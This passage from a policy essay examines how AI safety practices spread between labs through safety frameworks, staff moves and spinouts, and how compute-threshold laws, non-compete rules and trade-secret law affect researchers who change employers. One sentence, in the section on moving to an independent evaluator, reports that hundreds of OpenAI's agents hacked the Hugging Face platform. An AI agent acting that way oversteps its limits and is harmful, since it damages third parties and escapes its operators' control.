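The safety framework is the easiest practice to trace. It is a developer's published set of rules for testing dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under it, the company would test its models for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that crossed a set threshold would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training more capable models until they were.

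| Company | First framework | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Britain was preparing the first AI safety summit |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | The summit had taken place in November |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | The second summit, in Seoul, opened days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | A deadline set in Seoul fell that month |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | The same deadline |

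Little of this seems to result from people changing jobs. Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's preparedness team when it published its framework, had come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, not from Anthropic. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris. Meta and xAI both published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit, and job moves are unlikely to explain that timing.

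Staff moves mattered more at the start. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and so had Beth Barnes, the founder of METR (then called ARC Evals), which helped Anthropic write its policy. People who had left OpenAI therefore helped develop the practice elsewhere, and OpenAI adopted its own version once Anthropic's was public. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique of the company, lists among the points in Anthropic's favour that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. This is the best case that staff moves spread caution, though nobody knows what the same people would have achieved if they had stayed at OpenAI.

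Companies face no penalty for breaking promises made at a summit, and some signatories did much less than others. Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai also signed in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, found that Z.ai had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

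Companies have also copied each other in weakening safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Competition explains the pattern better than staff moves do, because a promise to pause alone puts a lab at a greater disadvantage when its rivals have dropped theirs.

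Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers also became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. Many researchers moved between labs in 2025, so mobility was evidently not enough to keep disclosure standards from slipping.

### What safety staff bring with them

Anyone can copy a framework, but running its tests takes know-how. A model may fail a test of a dangerous skill because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools. Getting a model to show everything it can do is called elicitation, and the index praised Anthropic for doing it well. Someone who has done this for years knows which weak results to distrust, and others can learn little of that from a published framework.

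In early 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Scandinaro would become head of preparedness, the executive responsible for catastrophic risks. Sam Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate".

OpenAI's preparedness team had changed heads often. OpenAI moved Madry from the post to work on AI reasoning in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela then took over, but stepped down within a year to become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI, the newsletter Obsolete reported. In December 2025, Fortune reported that the company was looking for a new head. With that much turnover, a new head may spend months relearning what predecessors knew.

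The evidence of what changed after Scandinaro arrived is mixed. The index, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Risk assessment is close to the job Scandinaro took on. But OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, and the index recommended removing company leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that its safety tests can stop a launch. It is hard to credit one recruit with any of this, because a few months is little time to change a large company and some of the testing must have been under way before Scandinaro joined.

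Jan Leike had moved in the opposite direction in May 2024, from OpenAI to Anthropic. Fortune (2024) described his new position as "basically the same job" and suggested that a commitment to safety could help companies recruit. Anthropic gained an experienced leader for work it already took seriously, and OpenAI dissolved his former team. If safety staff usually move to the most careful lab, caution will become concentrated there and decline at other labs.

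### The spinouts' safety records

If founders carried good safety practices with them, new labs should be about as careful as the ones they left. Three of the nine companies in the index are spinouts from other labs, and their results differ widely.

| Spinout | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Overall grades of founders' former labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | OpenAI: C |
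| xAI | F | D | Google DeepMind: C; OpenAI: C |
| Mistral AI | F | F | Google DeepMind: C; Meta: D+ |

Anthropic came first of the nine companies in the index, xAI seventh and Mistral last. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that founders from a relatively careful lab can build a much less careful one. The founders' beliefs seem to matter more than where they had worked. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly out of concern about safety, while the index found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier models.

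Timing explains part of the difference. The founders of xAI and Mistral started their companies in the spring of 2023, before any lab had published a safety framework, so they had none to take with them. But they have had more than three years to catch up. xAI has published a framework, but the index found no procedure connecting its thresholds to release decisions, and no data from xAI on whether its models can do AI research. The invented company Alder had to delay that kind of work. A researcher who took such work from Anthropic to xAI would leave a lab that the index praised for testing whether models can do it.

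The index leaves out the other spinouts: Character.AI, Safe Superintelligence, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab, and newer companies such as Discovery Loop and Mirendil. Outsiders usually learn how a lab tests its models from the report it publishes with each release. Thinking Machines has described how it built Inkling, but that description is not a rule for what the company will do if a test finds a dangerous ability. Safe Superintelligence plans no early product and Discovery Loop is only months old, so they have had little occasion to publish a model report, although both have aims that a strict safety rule might well restrict.

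### Which laws reach a new lab

A law could require new labs to adopt safety practices that their founders didn't bring from their former employers. The main laws apply only above a certain amount of training compute, and under the American ones, the heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | None for basic duties; more than $500 million for a safety framework | Report on new models and serious incidents; large companies also publish a framework |
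| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | Publish a framework and report incidents |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | None | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. The European duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. The EU also places lighter duties, mostly about documentation and copyright, on general-purpose models trained with more than roughly 10²³ operations.

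The estimated pretraining compute of Thinking Machines' Inkling model is just over the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but only about a ninth of the threshold in California and New York. Two years after its founding, Thinking Machines, one of the best-funded spinouts, was therefore probably subject to Europe's strictest duties for general-purpose models, but not to SB 53.

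Birch could stay outside all three laws for longer. If it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but had no sales, California would require Birch to issue a report when it released the model, give notice of serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but not to publish a safety framework. If Birch ran many small experiments instead, it would stay below the compute threshold.

It could also adapt a model that another company had released. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does this generally becomes responsible for a new model only if the changes use more than a third of the original's training compute. The European duties also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market, so they would hardly affect a lab that kept its models in-house. SB 53 does require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This would apply to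 Alder, because of its large revenues, but not to Birch.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

If the laws miss many new labs and company promises are weakening, much depends on where cautious people choose to work. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, appealed to them publicly in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also wrote that each American company claims to be the only one that would use such powerful AI morally.

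In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic employee who joined in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team, describes how that belief can change a company. People who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify safety compromises that help it stay there. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually came to see advancing it as desirable. If this account is right, cautious staff may make matters worse by staying, because their presence helps persuade others that the company deserves to win.

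Bengio also offered an alternative, his non-profit LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His advice calls for some caution because he was recruiting for his own organisation, but that also means he wasn't asking people to give up research.

The best-known reply came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who called this kind of appeal SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By this he meant the view that worried employees should quit whatever their role, even if their company is better than its competitors. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Many good futures would then depend on companies whose staff take the danger seriously, and telling those people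 to leave damages that fallback.

For example, suppose 40 of the 200 researchers on Alder's project would object if managers skipped a safety test, and 20 of them resign in protest. Alder spends a few months recruiting 20 replacements. People who apply after a public protest tend to be comfortable with the work, and only one of the recruits would object. The project again has 200 researchers, but the number who would object has fallen from 40 to 21.

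A departure can also change the minds of those who remain. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation in September differed from earlier ones because key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. To restore the original number of objectors at Alder, 19 of the 160 colleagues who had not objected before, or about one in eight, would have to change their minds because of the 20 resignations. That seems possible after a well-publicised resignation but unlikely after a quiet one, and it also requires some sympathetic people to stay.

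Mowshowitz agreed that a global pause may well not happen, and called this Alexander's strongest point. But he thought reasonable forms of protest would probably help even without a pause, though he admitted the effect was uncertain. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised a more fundamental objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argued that the fallback amounts to the same plan as openly nationalist calls to win the AI race, which is that we are the good guys and so should get there first. Every lab can reason this way, and if they all do, the race speeds up.

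Staff could also stay at a lab and ask it to stop the dangerous work. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed that a company halt its frontier training, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if no other company followed. Irving (2026) argued in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had mostly attacked a weaker version of a pause. Irving's version would keep the objectors at the company, although some researchers who care mainly about frontier work would presumably resign when reassigned.

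Bengio's case is strongest for people who make models more capable, and Alexander's for people who can stop or change a launch. Coxon worked on pretraining, so the resignation took skill away from the race without removing a safety check. If the head of a testing team resigned, the lab could be just as capable but less likely to notice a problem. Many jobs fall between these two. Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, according to Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Such work may make a model both better behaved and easier to sell.

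### When a move lowers risk

When someone who mainly improves capabilities changes employers, risk falls only if the new employer would use those improvements more carefully than the old one, or if the person stops doing that work. Moving from a lab with working safety tests to one without them will usually raise risk, however cautious the person is, because one engineer on a training team can seldom make an employer run tests it doesn't already run.

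A safety specialist can do the most good at a lab that lacks the specialist's skills and is willing to act on the results. OpenAI had a vacancy, a framework and outside testers when it hired Scandinaro, so the move had a good chance of helping. A specialist who joined xAI would have more to do, but might accomplish less unless the company first agreed to delay a release after a failed test.

The old employer's response can reverse the effect. The two labs together gained a safety specialist if Anthropic replaced Scandinaro with someone equally good, but if it left the work undone, a specialist only moved from the better-graded lab to the worse-graded one. Leike's move probably did less good than it seemed to at the time, because OpenAI dissolved his team instead of finding it a new leader.

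Moving to an independent evaluator avoids some of these problems, since the person no longer helps any lab compete. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, a problem that one company's safety team cannot fix. The evaluator METR can examine several companies, and it investigated an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But an evaluator sees only what a company lets it see, and someone who leaves a lab's safety team loses the access that came with the job.

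## Where can a non-compete clause keep a researcher from joining a rival?

A researcher who resigns from a lab in San Francisco can usually start at a rival the next day, while someone who leaves the same job in London may have to wait six months or a year. Most of the difference comes from the non-compete clause, a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. California courts will not enforce one against an ordinary employee, but British courts will if the employer can show that it is reasonable.

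Press accounts often confuse non-competes with notice periods and garden leave, which can also delay a researcher's start at a new lab. During a notice period, the researcher has resigned but is still employed by the old lab. The lab may put the researcher on garden leave for that time, which the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) defines as a period of employment with full salary and benefits but no active work. A non-compete begins only after the job ends, so a researcher can serve three months of notice and then be barred from joining a rival for another six.

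### California

California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. Some federal courts used to make an exception for narrow clauses that ruled out only a few employers. The California Supreme Court rejected that exception in 2008, and since January 2024 the section has expressly voided employee non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored". It also applies to contracts that the restrained person never signed, so two labs probably could not get around it by promising not to hire each other's researchers.

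The exception that matters most for AI companies covers people who sell a business. A buyer pays partly for goodwill, such as reputation and customer loyalty, and would lose much of it if the seller opened a competitor right away. Freshfields' *Non Competes in California* (2025) explains that an owner who sells all of their shares may agree not to compete in the area where the business operated, as long as the buyer carries on a similar business there. Lawyers generally assume that a court would accept a limit of three or four years after the sale.

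Suppose Alder bought Birch outright and each of Birch's eight founders sold a 5 percent stake. Alder could then lawfully keep them away from rivals for about three years, although it could not lawfully do so at all when they first resigned. The three years would have to start at the sale. If they started when a founder left Alder, a court might treat the promise not to compete as a term of employment and void it.

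This exception is hard to use in an AI deal. Staff who hold only unexercised share options have no ownership to sell, so a buyer cannot bind them this way. Buying a stake below 1 percent may look like a pretext for restraining an employee. An AI company with customers everywhere would want a worldwide ban, which Freshfields thinks courts would rarely uphold, and a Californian judge will not narrow an excessive clause to make it lawful. In 2024 a state appeal court made non-competes slightly easier to enforce against owners who sell only part of their stake, by asking whether the clause was reasonable instead of voiding it automatically.

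Licence-and-hire deals do not fit the exception well, because the large company does not buy the start-up. If Google had obtained a valid four-year non-compete from Noam Shazeer in its August 2024 deal with Character.AI, it could have kept him from joining a rival until August 2028. He announced his move to OpenAI 22 months after the deal.

Two more California laws took effect in January 2024. SB 699 makes a void non-compete unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed it, and forbids employers from trying to enforce it. An employee who sues and wins can recover legal fees, but an employer who wins cannot. AB 1076 gave employers until 14 February 2024 to notify current and recent staff individually that the non-compete clauses in their contracts were void. Each violation can cost an employer up to $2,500, according to *California Doubles Down on its Noncompete Prohibition* (Devitt,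 Costello and O'Donnell, 2024).

California's SB 699 seems to help a researcher who signed a non-compete in London or Miami and then took a job in San Francisco, but its reach is uncertain. Devitt and colleagues considered it an open question whether the law would protect an employee outside California. According to Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California’s New Non-Compete Law*, several federal courts but no Californian appeal court had ruled on the law a year after it took effect. A court in England does not have to follow a Californian statute and could order the researcher to stop working for the new employer.

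Well-paid researchers may also have less protection than their junior colleagues against having to argue their cases in another state's courts. California's Labor Code largely prevents employers from forcing Californian staff to do so. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) describes the main exception as employees whose own lawyers helped negotiate the contract, and a researcher with a multimillion-dollar offer is likely to have had such a lawyer.

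### Washington, Florida and the failed federal ban

Washington State, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, will ban non-competes for all workers from 30 June 2027. The governor signed the ban in March 2026, and it also voids clauses that people have already signed. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026) calls the idea that even highly paid employees bargain over these terms "largely a legal fiction".

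Until then, Washington bans non-competes only for employees who earn less than about $126,859 a year, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026). Almost all frontier researchers earn more than that. A researcher at Microsoft's Washington head office could therefore still face an enforceable non-compete in spring 2027, while a colleague in its California offices could not.

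By WorldatWork's count, Washington will be one of seven states, including Montana and Wyoming, with a broad ban on non-compete clauses. Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) leaves out those two and lists five. Other states allow the clauses within various limits.

Florida has gone furthest in the opposite direction. Since July 2025, its CHOICE Act has let companies and high-earning employees agree to a notice period or a non-compete, each of up to four years. The company must pay full salary and benefits throughout the notice period (Adams, 2025, *Enhanced Noncompetition Bill Becomes Law in Florida*), but the Act does not require pay during the non-compete.

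An employer normally has to persuade a court that a restraint is justified before the court will stop an employee from taking a new job. In Florida, if the agreement qualifies, a judge must block the move as soon as the employer applies, and the employee then has to argue for release. Faegre Drinker's *Florida’s CHOICE Act Takes Permitted Employer Protections to a New Level* (2025) describes this as effectively reversing the burden of proof.

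Florida's CHOICE Act applies to people who work mainly in Florida and, according to RumbergerKirk's *Florida’s CHOICE Act Changes the Landscape for Restrictive Covenants*, to agreements under Florida law with companies based in the state. None of the best-known frontier labs has its headquarters there, so few of their researchers are likely to have signed such terms. But if a Florida company opened an office in San Francisco and used its Florida contract there, Florida law would direct a judge to enforce a clause that California law forbids the company to enforce.

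A national rule would have removed these conflicts. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a ban on nearly all non-competes. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, ruling that Congress had not given the agency the power to make it. The FTC later dropped its appeals. In September 2025 it opened a public inquiry into the clauses, according to the British Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). The agency can still challenge particular employers' clauses as unfair competition, but only by bringing a separate case against each employer, so for most researchers state law decides whether a non-compete can be enforced.

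### Google DeepMind in London

In Britain, as in California, a non-compete is unenforceable by default, but a British employer can enforce one by showing that it is reasonable, meaning it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. The most common length is six months, followed by 12 months. The Department for Business and Trade says courts are likely to accept a longer one only in exceptional cases.

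A clause can also keep a researcher from moving even if no one goes to court over it. The loser of a British lawsuit usually pays the winner's legal costs, so even an employee with a good argument against the clause may decide to wait for it to expire. OpenAI or Meta could pay a recruit's costs, but the recruit would still have to wait for a judge to rule, and most of a six-month restriction might have passed by then.

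In March 2025, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had become a vice-president at Microsoft AI, wrote on X that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and non-competes. He urged them not to sign such contracts. His post brought DeepMind's contracts to public attention, but Microsoft had an interest in the outcome because it could hire the same people.

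Former employees told Business Insider that six-month non-competes were common for DeepMind researchers and engineers, including some who worked on the Gemini models, and that senior researchers could face a year. DeepMind kept paying their salaries while they waited, according to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. British law does not require employers to do this, but paying probably makes the restriction easier to defend in court and certainly gives the researcher less reason to fight it.

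Google replied that its contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used non-competes "selectively" because of the sensitive nature of the work. TechSpot reported that some leavers said they had lost jobs at start-ups that would not wait. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that others thought about moving to California.

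These accounts come from a few anonymous people, so they don't show how many DeepMind contracts contain a non-compete or how often Google insists on one. At least one very senior researcher seems to have moved quickly. David Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, was already a legal entity in November 2025, two months before DeepMind confirmed that he had left. He may have negotiated a release, or his contract may not have contained a non-compete.

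### What the British government plans to change

In November 2025 the government asked for views on four ways to restrict non-competes, and their effects on frontier researchers would differ greatly.

- **A ban below a salary threshold** would probably miss them. The highest example the working paper gives of a British threshold is £125,140 a year, and people who train frontier models often earn far more.
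- **A limit on length** would help them. Three months, which the previous government had proposed, would cut the longest restraints reported at DeepMind by three-quarters.
- **Combining the two** would have the same effect on high earners as the limit alone.
- **A complete ban** would leave DeepMind with notice periods, garden leave and its other contract terms.

The working paper also raises the possibility of limits based on company size, such as three months for companies with more than 250 employees and six months for smaller ones. DeepMind could then keep a researcher from joining a rival for three months, while a small spinout could restrict the same person for six, which would make it easier to take know-how out of a large lab than to bring it back.

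In September 2026, 22 start-up founders and executives, some from AI companies, asked ministers to ban non-competes and to curb long notice periods and garden leave. They argued that no company wants to drop its restrictions while competitors keep theirs, as Koopman (2026) reports in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*. On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation to stop non-competes being a barrier to hiring for promising start-ups. He gave no details of how it would work, according to Crane (2026) in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*.

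Finance and consulting groups responded within days by asking the government to reform non-compete clauses instead of abolishing them, Ingham (2026) reported in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*. The autumn Budget gave employers little more clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*, so the reasonableness test still applies.

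A ban on non-competes alone might change little at DeepMind. *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) predicts that firms would use more garden leave instead. DeepMind could replace a six-month non-compete with six extra months of notice, tell the researcher to stay at home, and pay the same salary it reportedly pays during the non-compete now. Some finance and technology companies already require up to 18 months' notice, according to *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses* (Lyon, 2026).

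### Continental Europe and China

Many countries allow non-competes only if the employer pays for them, including Germany, Italy and France, where Mistral AI is based. Switzerland requires no payment, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have had research staff in Zurich. In China, home to DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, employers may impose non-competes on senior managers, senior technical staff and others who have a duty of confidentiality. Most frontier researchers would fall into one of those groups.

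| Place | Longest non-compete for an employee | Must the employer pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| California | None | Not applicable |
| Washington State | None from 30 June 2027 | Not applicable from that date |
| Florida | Four years under the CHOICE Act | No |
| United Kingdom | No fixed limit; rarely more than 12 months | No |
| France | No fixed limit in statute; courts require a reasonable length | Yes |
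| Germany | Two years | Yes, at least half of previous pay |
| Switzerland | Three years, except in special circumstances | No |
| China | Two years | Yes, monthly; 30 percent of previous pay if the contract names no figure |

The maximum doesn't reliably show how long a researcher will wait. A German employer that wanted the full two years would have to pay each person at least a year's salary. It might do that for the designer of a training method but not for everyone who used the method. A Swiss employer could impose two years without paying, although a judge could shorten an excessive restraint.

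### Recruiting colleagues and giving up shares

A contract may leave a researcher free to join a rival but forbid them to recruit former colleagues. This would matter more to Birch than to someone leaving alone. If one of Alder's eight researchers persuaded the other seven to resign, that person could be in breach even if all eight were free to work wherever they liked. British courts can enforce such a ban if it is reasonable. California courts have struck down some of these bans under section 16600, according to Devitt and colleagues, so Alder could not count on a court enforcing one there.

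The prospect of losing money can also keep people from leaving. Almost everywhere, an employee who resigns stops earning shares that have not yet vested, whether they join a rival or retire. A forfeiture-for-competition clause is harsher because it takes away pay or benefits only if the person goes to a competitor. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington State Dramatically Expands Noncompete Ban* (2026), the new Washington law treats such a clause as a kind of non-compete and will void it. The British working paper lists such clauses among the ways employers might respond to a ban.

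Neither form of forfeiture prevents a move if the next employer covers the loss, as Microsoft was prepared to do for OpenAI's staff in 2023. Forfeiture is therefore a weak restraint on a researcher going to Meta, but a much stronger one on a researcher starting a company with little cash.

These terms all restrict where people work or whom they recruit. A researcher who is free to join a rival immediately still has a duty to keep the old employer's secrets.

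### The same resignation in London and San Francisco

Suppose a researcher resigns to join a rival lab. The employer's San Francisco contract requires no notice, but its London contract requires three months' notice, followed by a non-compete of six months, or 12 months for senior staff. The notice period is an assumption, while the non-competes match those that former DeepMind employees described.

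| Where the researcher works | Earliest start at the rival |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | 5 January 2027 |
| London, six-month non-compete | Early October 2027 |
| London, 12-month non-compete | Early April 2028 |

Many British contracts subtract time spent on garden leave from the non-compete. If this one did, and the researcher spent the whole notice period on garden leave, the London dates would be earlier, in early July 2027 and early January 2028. In San Francisco, most people would take longer than a day to change employers, if only to hand over their work. Barboni (2026) argues for a British ban in *Non-compete clauses are restraining Britain's talent market*, noting that a senior American recruit can start work within weeks.

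The London researcher could also ask the rival for a job in San Francisco. After the notice period ended in early April, SB 699 might protect them there, which would let them start six months or a year sooner. Google would be taking a risk if it tried to stop them, because an employee could easily sue it in California, where it has its headquarters. The researcher would also be taking a risk, because an English court might still enforce the contract. That could be a serious problem for someone with a home in London or plans to return.

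How much a delay matters depends on what the researcher knows. Take again the recruit whose methods are three times as efficient as the new employer's, an advantage that lasts a year if methods available to everyone improve threefold a year. After a wait of *t* years, what remains is:

remaining advantage = 3 ÷ 3ᵗ

The advantage falls from 3 to about 1.7 after six months and to 1.3 after nine, where 1 means no advantage. The San Francisco researcher would arrive with nearly the full advantage, while the London researcher with the longer non-compete would arrive 15 months later with methods the rival could already have found elsewhere.

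This calculation suits a training recipe better than other kinds of know-how. Skill at keeping a huge cluster of chips running and judgement about which experiments deserve computing power should both lose value more slowly. A secret that nobody else discovers may not lose value at all. But the researcher also misses months of practice with newer models and may have to catch up on arrival. One former DeepMind employee called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would want to sign someone who couldn't start until then.

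A wait this long could make a large difference to a safety delay. Alder's eight researchers resigned to found Birch and resumed the work after four months, so two-thirds of the twelve-month delay was lost. In London, three months' notice and an enforceable six-month non-compete would have stopped them from opening a competing company for nine months, and a 12-month non-compete would have kept them out until after the delay had ended. This holds only if a British court would have upheld the clauses and none of the eight would have moved to California. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their headquarters in California, so a project like Alder's would quite likely have been there from the start, in which case Alder could not have used a non-compete to hold any of the researchers.

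## What does trade-secret law stop a departing researcher from taking?

California labs cannot enforce non-competes against their researchers, so trade-secret law is their main legal protection once researchers leave. It works fairly well against someone who copies files, but much less well against someone who remembers what the lab learned.

A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. An American company can sue under state law or the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Either way, it must show that the defendant acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it without permission.

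### Skill, recipes and failures

Workers may use their general skill and experience anywhere, even if a former employer paid for the training. English courts take much the same view. A researcher who learned at Alder how to find the fault in a failing training run can use that skill at Birch. But the exact data mix and order of training stages behind Alder's best model could be a trade secret if Alder kept them confidential and other labs had not worked them out.

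Many useful lessons fall between ordinary professional knowledge and trade secrets. Suppose the researcher has learned that one kind of data helps most late in training. This is ordinary professional knowledge if most frontier labs know it, but it may be a trade secret if only Alder does. The researcher may not be able to tell which, because labs publish so little about how they train their best models.

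A recipe can be a trade secret even if the researcher carries it only in memory, because the federal Act covers information however its owner stores it. In 1999 Washington State's Supreme Court held that insurance salespeople who had memorised a client list had no more right to use it than if they had taken a copy. Some courts elsewhere have been more lenient about information an employee remembered without trying to. Alder's bigger problem would be proving that the researcher took the recipe to Birch. Remembering it would not leave the kind of record that downloading a file usually does, and Birch could lawfully use the same recipe if it had discovered it independently.

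Negative know-how, or knowledge of what failed, can be a trade secret too. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for almost every state's law, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. But a ban on using such knowledge seems very hard to obey. The recruit in the earlier example remembered ten failed ways to build Alder's automated experiments, which saved the new team ten weeks. To obey, the recruit would have to let colleagues spend two weeks on an experiment that was bound to fail. A judge could keep the recruit off the project instead, but Alder would first need evidence, and skipping an experiment leaves none in Birch's code.

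### Can a court block the new job?

It is hard to catch former employees using what they remember, so some employers have asked courts to stop them from starting the new job. Under this argument, known as inevitable disclosure, someone who does nearly the same work for a competitor will end up relying on the old employer's secrets, even with the best intentions. In the best-known case, a federal appeals court in 1995 upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo executive out of a job at Quaker, the owner of Gatorade, for about five months. The executive knew PepsiCo's plans for the coming year, and the court doubted he could set them aside.

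The argument is quite convincing as a description of how people think. A researcher choosing between two training methods cannot forget that one of them failed at the last lab. But a court order based on the argument has the effect of a non-compete that the researcher never signed, and a California appeal court rejected it for that reason in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). In California, knowing a secret is not misappropriation, even if the researcher seems likely to use it. Many other states accept the argument, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden.

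A judge applying the Defend Trade Secrets Act may not prevent someone from taking a job. The judge may put conditions on the job but must base them on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, "and not merely on the information the person knows". An order also may not conflict with a state law against restraints on lawful work, so an employer in California cannot avoid the state's rules by suing under federal law. An employer in a state that accepts inevitable disclosure can still rely on that state's law.

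Alder would therefore have little chance of stopping its eight researchers from joining Birch on the basis of what they know. It would have a much better chance against a researcher who had copied the project's code.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he had stolen secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. xAI said he had quit three days after selling about $7 million of his shares and had admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li has denied wrongdoing.

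Five days after xAI sued, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. Until xAI confirmed the files were gone, he could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff.

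The restriction nearly blocked the job, but it depended on the files, not on what Li knew. He could have started work once xAI confirmed that he no longer had them. OpenAI withdrew its offer, so he never did.

The order was temporary and did not settle whether Li had stolen anything. xAI's case against him was still active in June 2026. Li also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), and his lawyer told the court that parts of the order could force Li to incriminate himself. No criminal charge against Li appears to have become public since.

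### xAI's case against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI as well. Eight xAI engineers and executives had left for OpenAI around the same time that summer. xAI alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account and that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code to a personal device before joining OpenAI. It also alleged that several of those who left had exchanged messages with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted app, and had downloaded xAI material while negotiating their offers.

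xAI argued that OpenAI had organised the departures to get its secrets, or had at least benefited from the theft. OpenAI replied that people were leaving xAI of their own accord, according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*. That is easy to believe, since all 11 of xAI's original co-founders had left by June 2026, as The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) pointed out.

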